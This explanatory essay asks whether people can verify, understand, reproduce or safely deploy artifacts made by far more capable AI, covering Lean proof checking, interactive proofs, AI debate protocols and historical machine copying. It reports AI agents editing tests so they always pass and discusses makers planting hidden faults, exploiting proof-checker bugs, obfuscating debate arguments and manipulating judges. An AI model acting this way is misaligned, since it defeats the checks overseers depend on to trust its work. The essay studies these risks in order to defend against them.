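# Can humans make use of artifacts produced by far more capable AI systems?

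## The question and the distinctions it needs

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. He had found it with Anthropic's AI system Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of computer code. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct based on computer checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). McBurnett (2026) points out in *After the heroes* that no human has read the whole proof.

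An artifact here means any finished product that someone can hand over, such as a proof, a program, an engineering design or a physical device. Its maker is whoever or whatever produced it. People have always used artifacts they could not have made themselves. Few people who take aspirin could synthesize it, but others can. If AI systems keep improving, they may hand over artifacts that no person or group of people could have produced. The capability gap is how far the maker's ability exceeds that of the people who receive the artifact. It varies by task, since a maker can be far ahead in number theory and behind in plumbing. What people could still do with artifacts as the gap widens matters for AI safety, because several plans for handling very capable AI systems depend on getting useful work out of them before anyone knows whether to trust them.

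### Four uses of an artifact

Someone who asks whether people could use such an artifact may be asking whether they could verify it, understand it, reproduce it, or deploy it safely. Success at one does not guarantee success at the others, even in ordinary cases.

Verifying an artifact means establishing that it meets a specification, which is an exact statement of what is required. A verification is only as good as its specification. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example from the mathematician Kevin Buzzard. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard writes this as a line of formal code about "natural numbers", which in that programming language include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the line is false, although it looks just like Fermat's theorem. This mistake does little harm, because nobody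 will manage to prove the line. A mistake that made the statement too easy to prove would be worse, because the check would succeed and people would wrongly believe the theorem had been proved. Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer* describes a prepaid electricity system that protected the wrong thing. Its designers secured the value on the customer's token but not the tariff code, so a forger could set the price at a fraction of a cent per kilowatt hour and keep a meter running almost for ever.

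Many artifacts, such as research plans and strategic advice, have no exact specification because nobody can write down in full what makes them good. Evaluating them depends entirely on a judge, the person or weaker AI model that must decide whether a stronger system's output is good.

To understand an artifact is to know why it works, well enough to explain it and to foresee what would happen if some part of it changed. People can verify that an artifact works without understanding it. Psychiatrists have used lithium for three-quarters of a century, and it remains the most common medicine for bipolar disorder, according to the review *Lithium Therapeutic Functions*. Yet researchers have not fully worked out how it acts, as Sakrajda and Rybakowski (2025) report in *The Mechanisms of Lithium Action*. Regulators also approve new drugs whose mechanisms are unclear. *Comparison of drug approvals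 of the FDA and EMA* (Lau and Seifert, 2025) sorted the novel drugs of 2013 to 2023 by mechanism, and put 49 of the 583 approved by the US regulator and 12 of the 424 approved by the European one in the class "unclear". Regulators can do this because their specification concerns outcomes. To win US approval, a drug needs to show safety and some efficacy, but its maker need not know the mechanism. Understanding the mechanism can still partly replace testing. According to *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)*, it lets researchers identify likely side effects, and a company with a well-understood drug can sometimes shorten or skip the middle phase of human trials.

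Mathematicians encountered this separation between verifying a proof and understanding it before AI systems began writing proofs. Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician, had lingering doubts about one of his own proofs, and a team under Johan Commelin checked it by computer. According to slides from Lean (2026), the team verified and even simplified the proof without fully understanding it. Opinions differ on the value of such a result. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman, writing in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), believes theorems that a computer has checked but regards this belief as an appeal to authority, and does not claim to know them before studying the proofs. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, goes further and proposes that mathematicians treat a proof no human can properly explain as incomplete, even after formal verification.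 His proposal concerns the purpose of mathematics and doesn't dispute the theorem's truth, so someone who needs only the theorem can still use it. But Tao also argues that many applications become feasible only after people have thoroughly absorbed the underlying theory. If so, people who need only the theorem may be rarer than they seem.

To reproduce an artifact is to make a working copy with one's own people, tools and materials. Anyone can copy the file that contains a proof or a program, but it is much harder to make the next one, for a slightly different problem. A device can be hard to reproduce even for people who understand how it works. An engineering student can explain how a computer chip works, but most countries could not manufacture a modern one, because they lack the machines, the materials and the tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people use but have not written down.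 Reverse engineering means working out from a finished artifact how it works or how to make it. According to *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, a study in which volunteers learned to make baskets, this is easy for simple tools but becomes less plausible as construction becomes causally opaque, meaning that it is hard to see how each step contributes to the result.

People can also reproduce what they do not understand. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has written about manioc, a root whose bitter varieties are poisonous unless cooks process them at length. Generations have passed on a procedure that works without knowing the reasons for several of its steps. But people who run out of their usual materials or move to a new environment have to adapt the technique, and *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that they will often need to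 know why it worked. Laboratory evidence on this is mixed. *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution* cites one experiment in which people improved a technology without causal understanding and another, with the same framework, in which understanding fostered improvement. These results need not conflict, since understanding can help without being necessary.

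To deploy an artifact safely is to use it in a particular setting without unacceptable harm. An article in Communications of the ACM gives the example of a gun that harms nobody when fired in an empty desert, pointed away from the shooter, but may kill when fired in a crowded mall, though it is equally reliable in both places. *Is There a Direct Correlation Between Reliability & Safety?* reprints a passage in which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson concludes that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, which is a property of the whole system. A verified artifact can therefore still do damage. But people can sometimes deploy an artifact safely while knowing little about how it might fail. *Beyond Normal Accidents* gives the example of lifeboats, which limit the consequences of a ship's sinking even if engineers did not predict the cause.

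### Certificates, proof assistants and kernels

Some answers come with a certificate, which is extra material that makes them quick to check. For example, someone could test whether 8,051 is prime by trying one divisor after another, but given the factors 83 and 97, they can show that it isn't with a single multiplication. This check works regardless of who supplied the factors, how long the search took or what the supplier wanted. People disagree about how many of the tasks they care about allow certificates of this kind.

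Mathematics allows it to an unusual degree. A formal proof includes every step, even those that a journal proof leaves for a trained reader to fill in. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines it as a proof that has been exhaustively checked at the level of the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Such a proof generally has too many steps to check by hand, so mathematicians use a proof assistant, software in which a person or an AI system writes a proof and a computer checks every step. The most popular one among mathematicians is Lean, which is also a programming language, as Taylor (2026) explains in *Lean for the working mathematician*. Its users maintain a common library, Mathlib, which Hales puts at nearly 300,000 theorems and 2.5 million lines of code. A new proof can cite any of those theorems instead of proving it again.

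In outline, a Lean author writes the statement of a theorem and then a set of instructions for proving it. Large helper programs expand the instructions into a complete chain of elementary steps, and the kernel, a small program at the center of the system, accepts or rejects each step. The helper programs may be full of errors, and an AI system may have reached the proof by a route that nobody can follow, but a sound kernel will still reject any bad step. People therefore mostly need to trust the kernel, which is small enough for them to examine closely. They still have to check the specification themselves, because the kernel checks only that the proof establishes the statement, not that the statement means what they think it means.

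Any one proof checker can have bugs, so Lean's developers recommend running several independently written checkers on the same proof (Breitner 2026, *Riemann con leche*). By October 2026 Lean came with four additional kernels, according to its creator (de Moura 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof of its own consistency. Everything it accepts has a model in ordinary set theory, so it can accept a contradiction only if set theory is inconsistent or the software that runs con-leche has a fault. Claude wrote both con-leche and the consistency proof, with Breitner supervising heavily, and the older, official Lean kernel checked the proof. People therefore already use one AI-made artifact to check others. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, was more skeptical about the value of extra checkers. Writing in July, before con-leche,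 Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

### Honest mistakes and planted faults

A defect in an artifact may be an honest mistake or a planted fault, which the maker put in on purpose. Anderson and Needham made a similar distinction in computer security. They say that most engineers program Murphy's computer, on which things go wrong by accident. Anyone designing a system to withstand an enemy is programming Satan's computer, and must expect answers that are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". Schneier, in *Security Engineering*, uses the same two images and calls the second task "another matter entirely".

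Their main examples are cryptographic protocols, which let computers identify each other by exchanging perhaps two to five messages. Even protocols this short can contain flaws that go unnoticed for years. In 1982 Denning and Sacco published one that let the recipient of a message pose as its sender, and Abadi did not notice the flaw until 1994. Denning and Sacco had made an honest mistake, and the danger was that outsiders might find it later. A maker that plants a fault can also choose where to put it, perhaps with a good idea of where reviewers will look.

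This changes what a passed test is worth, and a little arithmetic shows by how much. Suppose a program either works on every input or is faulty, and people put the chance of a fault at 10 percent. They run it on 500 random inputs and every answer is right. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

odds of a fault after the tests = odds before × P(pass if faulty) ÷ P(pass if sound)

If the fault is an honest mistake that spoils 1 percent of inputs, a faulty program passes all 500 tests with probability 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent. The odds of a fault fall from 1 in 9 to about 0.0007, and people can be fairly comfortable relying on the program. But if the maker planted a fault that responds only to one particular 30-character password, the faulty program will almost certainly pass all 500 tests. The fraction on the right is then very nearly 1, so the chance of a fault stays at 10 percent, and a million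 more random tests would hardly change that. How strong the evidence from the same test results is therefore depends on an assumption about the maker that the tests do not check.

A check that covers every possible input, as a formal proof can, avoids this problem, but it gives a hostile maker a reason to attack the checker instead. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain bugs, from malicious ones, which try to mislead the user or exploit the system. It groups AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed with the malicious ones. It treats the check marks in Lean's editor as sufficient for everyday honest work. For a seriously malicious proof, it recommends that a person write the theorem statement separately, in a trusted environment. A tool called comparator then builds the submitted proof inside a sandbox (a sealed-off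 part of the computer), exports it as plain data, runs the kernel on it again outside the sandbox, and confirms that the proved statement matches the trusted one. Even then, people rely on Lean's logic, the kernel, comparator, the sandbox and their own care in writing the statement.

Proof checkers have accepted false proofs in practice. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers. It was false, but Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of an independent checker. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces this to two unrelated bugs, one in each program, and concludes that independent checking still works if users keep both programs up to date. That seems right for accidental errors. If each of two checkers misses one bad proof in a thousand, and they miss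 them independently, both will miss about one in a million. This calculation does not apply to a proof that someone has designed to exploit bugs in both. However, Breitner reported in December 2026 never having seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to. On the evidence so far, then, an AI planting faults in machine-checked proofs on its own initiative is a possibility that people prepare for rather than something they have observed.

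### What kinds of evidence there are

No one has yet received an artifact from a system that is better than people at everything. Current AI systems outperform people at some tasks and need their help with others, as the heavy supervision behind con-leche suggests. All the evidence about a wider and more general capability gap is therefore indirect.

Theorems about checking are the most exact evidence, and some hold even when the maker has unlimited ability and is trying to cheat. But they require a precise claim to check, which people often lack. Historical records describe many attempts to copy machines more advanced than the copier's own, and field studies show how much skill written instructions leave out. In both cases, however, the makers were human, and a recipient could in principle hire them, question them or train alongside them.

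The proofs, programs and designs that AI systems have produced in recent years are closer to the case in question, but the published examples are a selected sample. Tao warns that much of the public evidence about AI in mathematics is skewed by reporting bias, because people announce successes and keep quiet about failures, and often do not disclose how many attempts or how much human help a result took. Experiments with weaker judges avoid some of this problem, because the researchers set the capability gap themselves and can score the verdicts. But they need to know the right answer to score a verdict, so they mostly use questions that people can already settle in other ways.

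## What theory says about checking work one could not have done

Computer scientists have long compared the effort of finding an answer with the effort of checking one. Some of their theorems assume no limit on the ability of whoever supplies the answer, so they apply however wide the capability gap is. But these theorems cover only certain kinds of questions, and much of the disagreement about their value for AI-made artifacts is about which questions qualify.

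### Problems with short certificates

The basic notion is the class NP. It contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that someone can check quickly. More exactly, a problem belongs to NP if there are a checking procedure V and a polynomial p such that, for every question x,

the answer to x is "yes" ⇔ V(x, y) accepts for some certificate y of length at most p(|x|),

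where |x| is the length of x, and V's running time is also polynomial in |x|. A polynomial cost grows like a fixed power of the length, such as n², while an exponential cost may double each time the question gets one symbol longer. Theorists use polynomial time as a rough stand-in for "feasible".

In the earlier example of 8,051, someone who tries the primes in order reaches the factor 83 on the 23rd division, while checking 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. The gap grows quickly with the size of the number. If a 600-digit number is the product of two primes of similar size, the same search takes more than 10²⁹⁰ divisions, while a laptop can multiply the two factors in well under a millisecond. Faster search methods exist, but none known for ordinary computers runs in polynomial time.

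P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time without a certificate. Most researchers believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that some answers are quick to check but slow to find. Nobody has proved it, and The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still described it as unsolved on November 28. That same week, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP, about four hours apart. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that the Oxford researcher Varun Kanade thinks the original problem still needs new methods. A certificate for a problem in NP is quick to check by definition, whether or not P equals NP, so the open question matters less to people who receive artifacts than it might seem.

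A more serious limitation is that problems in NP are guaranteed to have short certificates only for "yes" answers. One factor proves that a number is composite, and one bad input proves that a program can crash. To show that no input crashes the program, someone has to rule out all of them, and for many questions of this form nobody knows a short certificate. Yet when people distrust an artifact's maker, they often most want to establish that something is absent from the artifact. A commenter on *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a post by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, gives the example of making sure that a plan contains no hidden message. Seeing the plan doesn't make this easy, even if there is no message.

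### Halting, Rice's theorem and proofs on request

Wentworth's post offers a counterexample to people who generalize from NP to everything else. A program halts if it eventually stops instead of running for ever. It is trivial to write a program that halts, such as one that prints "hello", but no tool can correctly decide for every program whether it halts. Suppose some tool H could. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D itself, then loops for ever if H's answer is "halts" and stops if the answer is "runs for ever". H would be wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist.

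Wentworth concludes that verification is easier than generation for problems in NP, which are by definition problems whose solutions are easy to verify. People can therefore assume that checking an artifact will be easier than making it only where a short certificate exists. Otherwise, they need a separate argument.

Many properties besides halting are undecidable. Rice's theorem covers every property that concerns what a program computes, rather than how its text looks, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. No single procedure can correctly decide such a property for all programs. The proof shows that a tool for deciding any such property could also decide halting. Suppose a tool could decide whether any given program ever outputs 7. To find out whether a program P halts, a person could write a new program that runs P silently and then outputs 7. The new program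 outputs 7 exactly when P halts, so the tool would solve the halting problem. Computer Things, a programming newsletter, includes perfect bug finders and perfect checkers of backwards compatibility among the tools the theorem rules out.

This is less discouraging than it looks for anyone who hopes to verify an AI-written program, because the theorem is about a tool that must handle every possible program and receives nothing except the program. Several commenters on Wentworth's post point out that people who commission a program can require the maker to supply a proof with it, and can reject both if the proof is too hard to check. For example, if a program contains a loop that repeats until a counter reaches zero, the proof that the loop halts can simply be that the counter starts at a whole number and falls by one on each pass. Researchers have developed this idea as proof-carrying code.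 *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, proves a version of Rice's theorem for both analysis and verification. It also makes precise the common belief that discovering true statements about a program is harder than checking statements that someone else supplies, which supports having the maker find the proof and the recipient check it.

The maker often already has the certificate. Another commenter offers a different counterexample, in which multiplying two large primes is easy, but a recipient who sees only the product has no known quick way to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. The maker still knows the two primes and can hand them over, and quick tests can confirm that each is prime. However, people who reject everything that lacks a proof will reject some artifacts that work, and a maker that reached a good design by something like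 intuition may have no proof to give.

In the rest of the exchange under the post, Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the original proposal for AI debate, says he thinks the halting example matters little for delegating work. He compares it to ordering a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If someone delivers a pile of 6.000001 inches, the customer can ask for a taller one. Wentworth answers that this strategy looks much worse when the maker is searching for cases that will fool both the customer and the customer's test. He thinks reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error.

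Christiano grants that verifying the security of arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software, because an attacker can concentrate on hiding one flaw while a defender has to cover the whole program. But once someone has found a flaw, others can usually confirm it quickly, and people could use AI systems to find flaws. When he looked at entries from the Underhanded C Contest, where programmers hide malicious behavior in innocent-looking code, he found that laypeople could recognize the tricks fairly soon after someone pointed them out. Wentworth replies that flaws too subtle to confirm would mostly go unnoticed, so their absence from the record is weak evidence against them. The contest entries were also written by humans, so they are a poor guide to what a far more capable AI system could hide.

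A third participant points out that confirming flaws one at a time never establishes that none remain, which seems the harder problem for Christiano. To establish that no flaws remain, people need a method that would have exposed a flaw if there were one.

### Questioning an untrusted prover

An interactive proof lets a checker ask questions instead of relying on a single message, as it does with a certificate. In 1985, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff studied what a checker could learn this way. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing power and a supply of random numbers exchanges messages with a prover that has unlimited computing power and that the verifier does not trust. The procedure must be complete, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, and sound, meaning that no prover can convince the verifier of a false one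 except with small probability. Repeating the procedure makes that probability smaller. If a dishonest prover has a 1/3 chance of passing one run, its chance of passing 20 independent runs is below one in three billion.

By about 1990 a series of papers had established exactly which problems have interactive proofs. The result is

IP = PSPACE,

where IP is the class of problems with interactive proofs and PSPACE is the class that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and as much time as it likes. PSPACE includes all of NP and the corresponding claims of absence. It also includes the question of who wins a board game of limited length if both sides play perfectly. A person could never work through every line of play in such a game, yet could learn the answer by questioning a prover who might be lying. The verifier must choose its questions at random. If the prover could predict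 them all, it could write out the whole conversation in advance, and the verifier would be back to checking an ordinary certificate.

The main tool behind this theorem is the sum-check protocol. A prover states the sum of a polynomial g over every way of setting its variables to 0 or 1. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ terms, far too many to add up, but the verifier can still evaluate g at any single point. Garvía Bosshard, Bootle and Sprenger (2024), in *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol*, set the procedure out as a recursion that removes one variable per round. A case with two variables is small enough to follow by hand. All arithmetic is modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 101. Let

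g(x, y) = x + 2xy + 3y

and suppose the prover claims that the four values of g, with x and y each 0 or 1, add up to 10.

1. The prover sends the polynomial 4X + 3. An honest prover gets this by leaving x free, as X, and adding g(X, 0) and g(X, 1). The verifier checks that its values at X = 0 and X = 1 add up to the claimed total: 3 + 7 = 10.
2. The verifier picks a random number, 5, and computes 4 × 5 + 3 = 23. The prover must now defend a smaller claim, that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 23.
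3. The prover sends 5 + 13Y, which should equal g(5, Y). The verifier checks that 5 + 18 = 23.
4. The verifier picks another random number, 7, and computes 5 + 13 × 7 = 96. It then evaluates g(5, 7) itself and gets 5 + 70 + 21 = 96. The numbers match, so it accepts.

The claim was true, since the four values are 0, 1, 3 and 6. Now suppose the prover claims 11 instead. It can't send 4X + 3, because 3 + 7 is not 11, so it has to send another line, such as 5X + 3. Two different lines meet in at most one point, and these two meet at X = 0. If the verifier happens to pick 0, the false line gives a true value and the prover can answer honestly from then on. If the verifier picks 5, the false line gives 28 when the correct value is 23, and the prover has another false claim to defend. It might send 5 + 18Y, which passes the next check because 5 + 23 = 28. But if the verifier then picks Y = 7, this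 line gives 131, which is 30 modulo 101, while the verifier's own calculation gives 96.

The prover thus gets at most one lucky number out of 101 in each of two rounds, so a false claim survives with probability at most 2/101, or about 2 percent. For n variables, each with degree at most k, the bound is nk divided by the size of the number system. Garvía Bosshard and colleagues state their theorem with the total degree of the polynomial, which would give 4/101 here, and note that the degree in each variable gives a tighter bound. *Distributed Statistical Zero-Knowledge Proofs via Sumcheck* (2026) gives the general argument that at the first round where the prover deviates, its polynomial differs from the honest one, and two such polynomials can agree at only a few points. Real systems use far larger moduli. With 100 variables of degree 3 and the prime 2⁶¹ − 1, a false claim survives with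 probability below 2 in 10¹⁶, however capable the prover is.

Replacing "a and b" with ab and "not a" with 1 − a turns a logical formula into a polynomial that equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. The polynomial's sum over all settings of the variables is therefore the number of solutions to the formula. A prover can show that no solution exists by using sum-check to show that this sum is zero, with a modulus too large for a nonzero count to wrap around to zero. Nobody knows a short written certificate that a formula has no solution that works in general.

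The PCP theorem, a later result in the same tradition, shows that a maker can rewrite a formal proof in a somewhat longer form that a verifier can check by reading a few randomly chosen symbols. The number of symbols it reads doesn't grow with the length of the proof, and it detects an invalid proof with 99 percent probability.

People have made mistakes when turning such theorems into working systems, and Garvía Bosshard and colleagues list several. In one proof system, the public setup data contained extra information that made the system insecure, which affected the cryptocurrency Zcash. The description of another understated the probability of successful cheating. Because of such mistakes, the researchers proved the security of sum-check in the proof assistant Isabelle. The mistakes are also a reason to treat the tiny error probabilities as properties of the mathematics and to judge each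 implementation separately.

### Debate between two AI systems

In step 4 the verifier evaluated g at (5, 7), although the original sum involved only zeros and ones. It could do so because it had a formula for g. People who judge whether an argument is convincing have no formula for their own judgment. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, think it implausible that anyone could adapt the techniques behind IP = PSPACE to human judgment, since this would require something like reading the code that implements that judgment.

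Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way around this in 2018. Two AI systems argue about whether an answer is correct, and a human judge decides who won. The opponent steers the argument towards a weak point, which is the role algebra plays in sum-check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a computer program. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The change's author responds by tracing the function step by step. The critic picks out one step, a call to a library, and the author cites the library's documentation. The critic then says that the installed version differs from the documented one. The judge only has to look up the version number, not understand the whole change.

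Irving and his coauthors proved that if both debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE. A correct answer is like a won position in a game because its defender has a good reply to every objection. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) objects to the focus on such hard problems and proposes that theory start from learning instead, since even a superhuman AI system is unlikely to solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems, let alone those of PSPACE-hard ones. This objection has more force for the honest debater, who must actually find the winning replies with limited ability, than for soundness, because a guarantee that holds against an unlimited liar also holds against a limited one.

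In 2020, Beth Barnes described a failure of this kind, the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into subclaims, one of which is false, without either side being able to tell which. Suppose a debater claims that a 600-digit product of two large primes is itself prime. The debater divides the possible factors, roughly the numbers up to 10³⁰⁰, into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters can run a fast test showing that the number is composite, so both know that at least one of these claims is false. But the honest debater would have to factor the number to find out which. If it guesses, and the dishonest debater splits each chosen interval into ten again, the chance of reaching a particular factor after 300 rounds is about 1 in 10³⁰⁰. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, this kind of obfuscation also emerged unprompted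 in Barnes's empirical work.

A 2024 protocol called doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making the debaters write out the complete argument in steps that a human could judge. This gives up debate's main advantage, that nobody has to write or read most of the argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead propose a debate in which the honest opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. In their prover-estimator debate, the prover, Alice, splits a claim into subclaims, and the estimator, Bob, assigns probabilities to them. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability it disputes, states whether the probability is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim in turn. After the last round, a human judge rules on a claim small enough to judge directly. Alice earns a reward for correctly predicting the direction of Bob's errors, and larger errors earn it more. In the factoring example, Bob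 can give each of the ten intervals a 1 in 10 chance of containing a factor. Alice knows no better than Bob where the factor lies, so it cannot show that any of these estimates is unreasonable, and the obfuscation earns it almost nothing.

The main theorem compares what Alice can expect to earn by honesty with what any strategy can earn:

honest Alice's expected payoff ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1)

any Alice's average payoff ≤ P(Alice's answer is correct)/ρ^(d+1) + η

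Here d is the number of levels of splitting, ρ measures how fragile the argument is, and η is a margin that Bob can shrink by spending more computation. If training pushes Alice to maximize its payoff, Alice should therefore answer nearly all questions correctly. Bob needs more computing power than Alice by a factor that grows like 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims Alice makes at a time. With ten subclaims the factor is about a billion, so the protocol is practical only if each split is small.

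The theorem assumes that an honest Alice can answer every subclaim in its own argument and that training reaches the equilibrium the theorem describes. It also assumes that both "yes" and "no" answers have arguments that people could in principle check in full. Human judgment is the final standard, so an error that human judges make consistently becomes part of what counts as correct.

The most restrictive assumption is stability. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each subclaim's truth value with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. Suppose the claim is that most published studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do. To overturn it, someone would have to discredit a quarter of the favorable studies, leaving only half of all studies in support, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies support the drug, a single error reverses the conclusion and ρ is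 50. In a mathematical proof with a million steps that must all be right, ρ is a million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore suggest that debaters might use Lean for mathematical subclaims and prover-estimator debate for fuzzier ones. Only the guarantee for an honest Alice needs stability. Without stability, the protocol will reject some true arguments, but an honest Bob can still win on average against false ones.

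The theorem was wrong in an earlier preprint because the definition of stability used conditional probabilities where it needed the overall probability of each subclaim. Its expert authors had missed this error, even though the argument was short and concerned catching flaws. Three of the coauthors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and repaired it. The corrected version of July 2026 also credits the proof assistant Lean with exposing Irving's incomplete understanding of earlier proofs.

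Li and colleagues have since simplified the protocol and strengthened its guarantee, which now holds for each question rather than only on average. Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive, in which case she loses at once, or picks a subclaim at random according to calculated weights. Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the studies support the drug, when in fact most do not. At least a quarter of the studies she calls favorable must then be misreported, so a random pick exposes a lie at least one time in four. If the chance at each level is at least 1/ρ, the chance over d levels is at least 1/ρ^d. For an argument with three levels and 99 subclaims at each split, checking everything would take 970,299 judgments. When ρ is 4, each debate catches a lie with probability at least 1 in 64, so about 300 debates catch it with 99 percent probability.

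They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can only consult human judgment case by case. A very sensitive argument therefore takes a lot of work to check, whatever the rules of the debate. A debate can also do harm even if its verdict is correct. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a protocol can produce a correct verdict without controlling what else the transcript conveys, and cites work in which language models manipulated beliefs without relying on directly false claims.

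### Planted faults and missing specifications

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient inspection of a finished artifact can find some planted faults. Requiring a proof can still protect people where inspection fails, because if a program violates its specification on even one input, no valid proof can show that it meets the specification on all of them. But the proof protects people only against behavior that the specification rules out.

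Writing the specification is harder than it sounds. Grinnell College's *Program Verification* (2007) explains that a proof of correctness needs formal pre-conditions and post-conditions, which state what must be true before and after the program runs. For a program that sorts a list of names, "the output is in alphabetical order" is not enough, because a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same names as the input, each the same number of times. Even this specification doesn't forbid the program from sending a copy of the list to somebody else.

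Sorting is about as well defined as a task can be. Li and colleagues describe a less well-defined task, in which an AI agent carries out a social science research project. The request would probably give a question and some data sources, but it might not tell the agent to avoid calculating hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and then presenting the most surprising one as though it had planned that analysis from the start. Researchers would consider this a serious fault, but checking the calculations would not reveal it. Li and colleagues also note that AI systems in slightly misconfigured training environments often find ways to cheat, such as editing the tests so that they always pass.

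Debate can handle vaguer claims than a proof assistant can, because a human judges the outcome. But everyone still has to agree at the start on a rule for drawing the conclusion from the subclaims. "Believe the claim if most sound studies support it" is such a rule, although people may disagree about which studies are sound. Nobody has written down an exact requirement for a request such as "design a good education policy", and people who agreed on every fact could still disagree about how to combine them.

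## The historical record of copying more advanced machines

Engineers have sometimes obtained a machine better than any they could build and tried to copy it. Some succeeded within a few years, and others were still behind after twenty years. These cases are the closest evidence on whether people could reproduce an advanced artifact, which the theory of checking does not settle.

### Campbell's missile

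In March 1941, John W. Campbell, editor of the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction*, asked his readers to imagine a time machine that could fetch a single object from fifty years in the future. As Rubin (2011) recounts in *Vacation in the Golden Age, Episode 21*, Campbell argued that even an amazing gadget would be useless, because nobody in 1941 had the industrial processes to produce it.

In his 1948 editorial *No Copying Allowed*, Campbell imagined an American guided missile of the late 1940s landing, 90 percent intact, near an American air base in about 1920. First-rate scientists with good laboratories examine it. Its engine is a ramjet, a tube open at both ends that relies on the missile's forward speed to compress the air, and it doesn't work below 250 miles per hour. Nothing in 1920 could fly that fast. The scientists fill the tank, start a fire that they have to put out, and conclude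 that the tube cannot be the engine. They recognize germanium in the tiny amplifiers, but their own purified germanium doesn't work, because the crystal needs the right amount of the right impurity. None of them can explain the empty silver-plated pipes, which guide radio waves. In the end they learn to make one component, a small resistor filled with clay and graphite.

The experts fail for different reasons. They test the engine under the wrong conditions. They know what the crystal is made of but not how to make it, and they lack the theory needed to understand the pipes. Campbell adds that if the missile had carried an atomic warhead, they would have found two lumps of unfamiliar metal and killed themselves by bringing them too close together.

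Campbell's story is fiction, and he chose the details to suit his conclusion. But the technologies were real, and he knew what engineers had needed to learn between 1920 and 1948 to build them. He also gave his experts no manual and nobody to ask, so they were worse off than people who receive an artifact from a cooperative maker.

### The B-29 and the Tu-4

Campbell believed that copying more advanced machines had only recently become impossible. A year before he wrote, the Soviet Union had shown that it was still possible when the technological gap was smaller.

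The B-29 Superfortress was the American bomber that dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima. The B-29 program cost about $3 billion, more than the project that developed the bomb, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009). The Soviet government asked for 120 B-29s as wartime aid and received none. But from July 1944, four came down in the Soviet Far East during the American bombing campaign against Japan. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan, so it interned the crews, secretly let them leave through Iran, and kept the aircraft.

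In June 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the B-29 within two years. Tupolev's engineers had three B-29s and the wreckage of a fourth. They took the *General H. H. Arnold Special* apart and kept *Ding Hao!* on the ground as a reference. They kept *Ramp Tramp* flying to gather test data and train the crews who would fly the copy. They stripped *Cait Paomat II*, which had crashed, for parts.

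Workers measured, photographed, weighed and described every piece they removed, and analyzed its material. Special teams then found a factory to duplicate each piece. According to CBS News' *Piece By Piece*, workers recorded about 105,000 parts and produced 40,000 detailed drawings, and 900 factories and research institutes took part. Some accounts instead give 105,000 as the number of drawings. People worked 12 to 14 hours a day, seven days a week, under threat of exile to Siberia.

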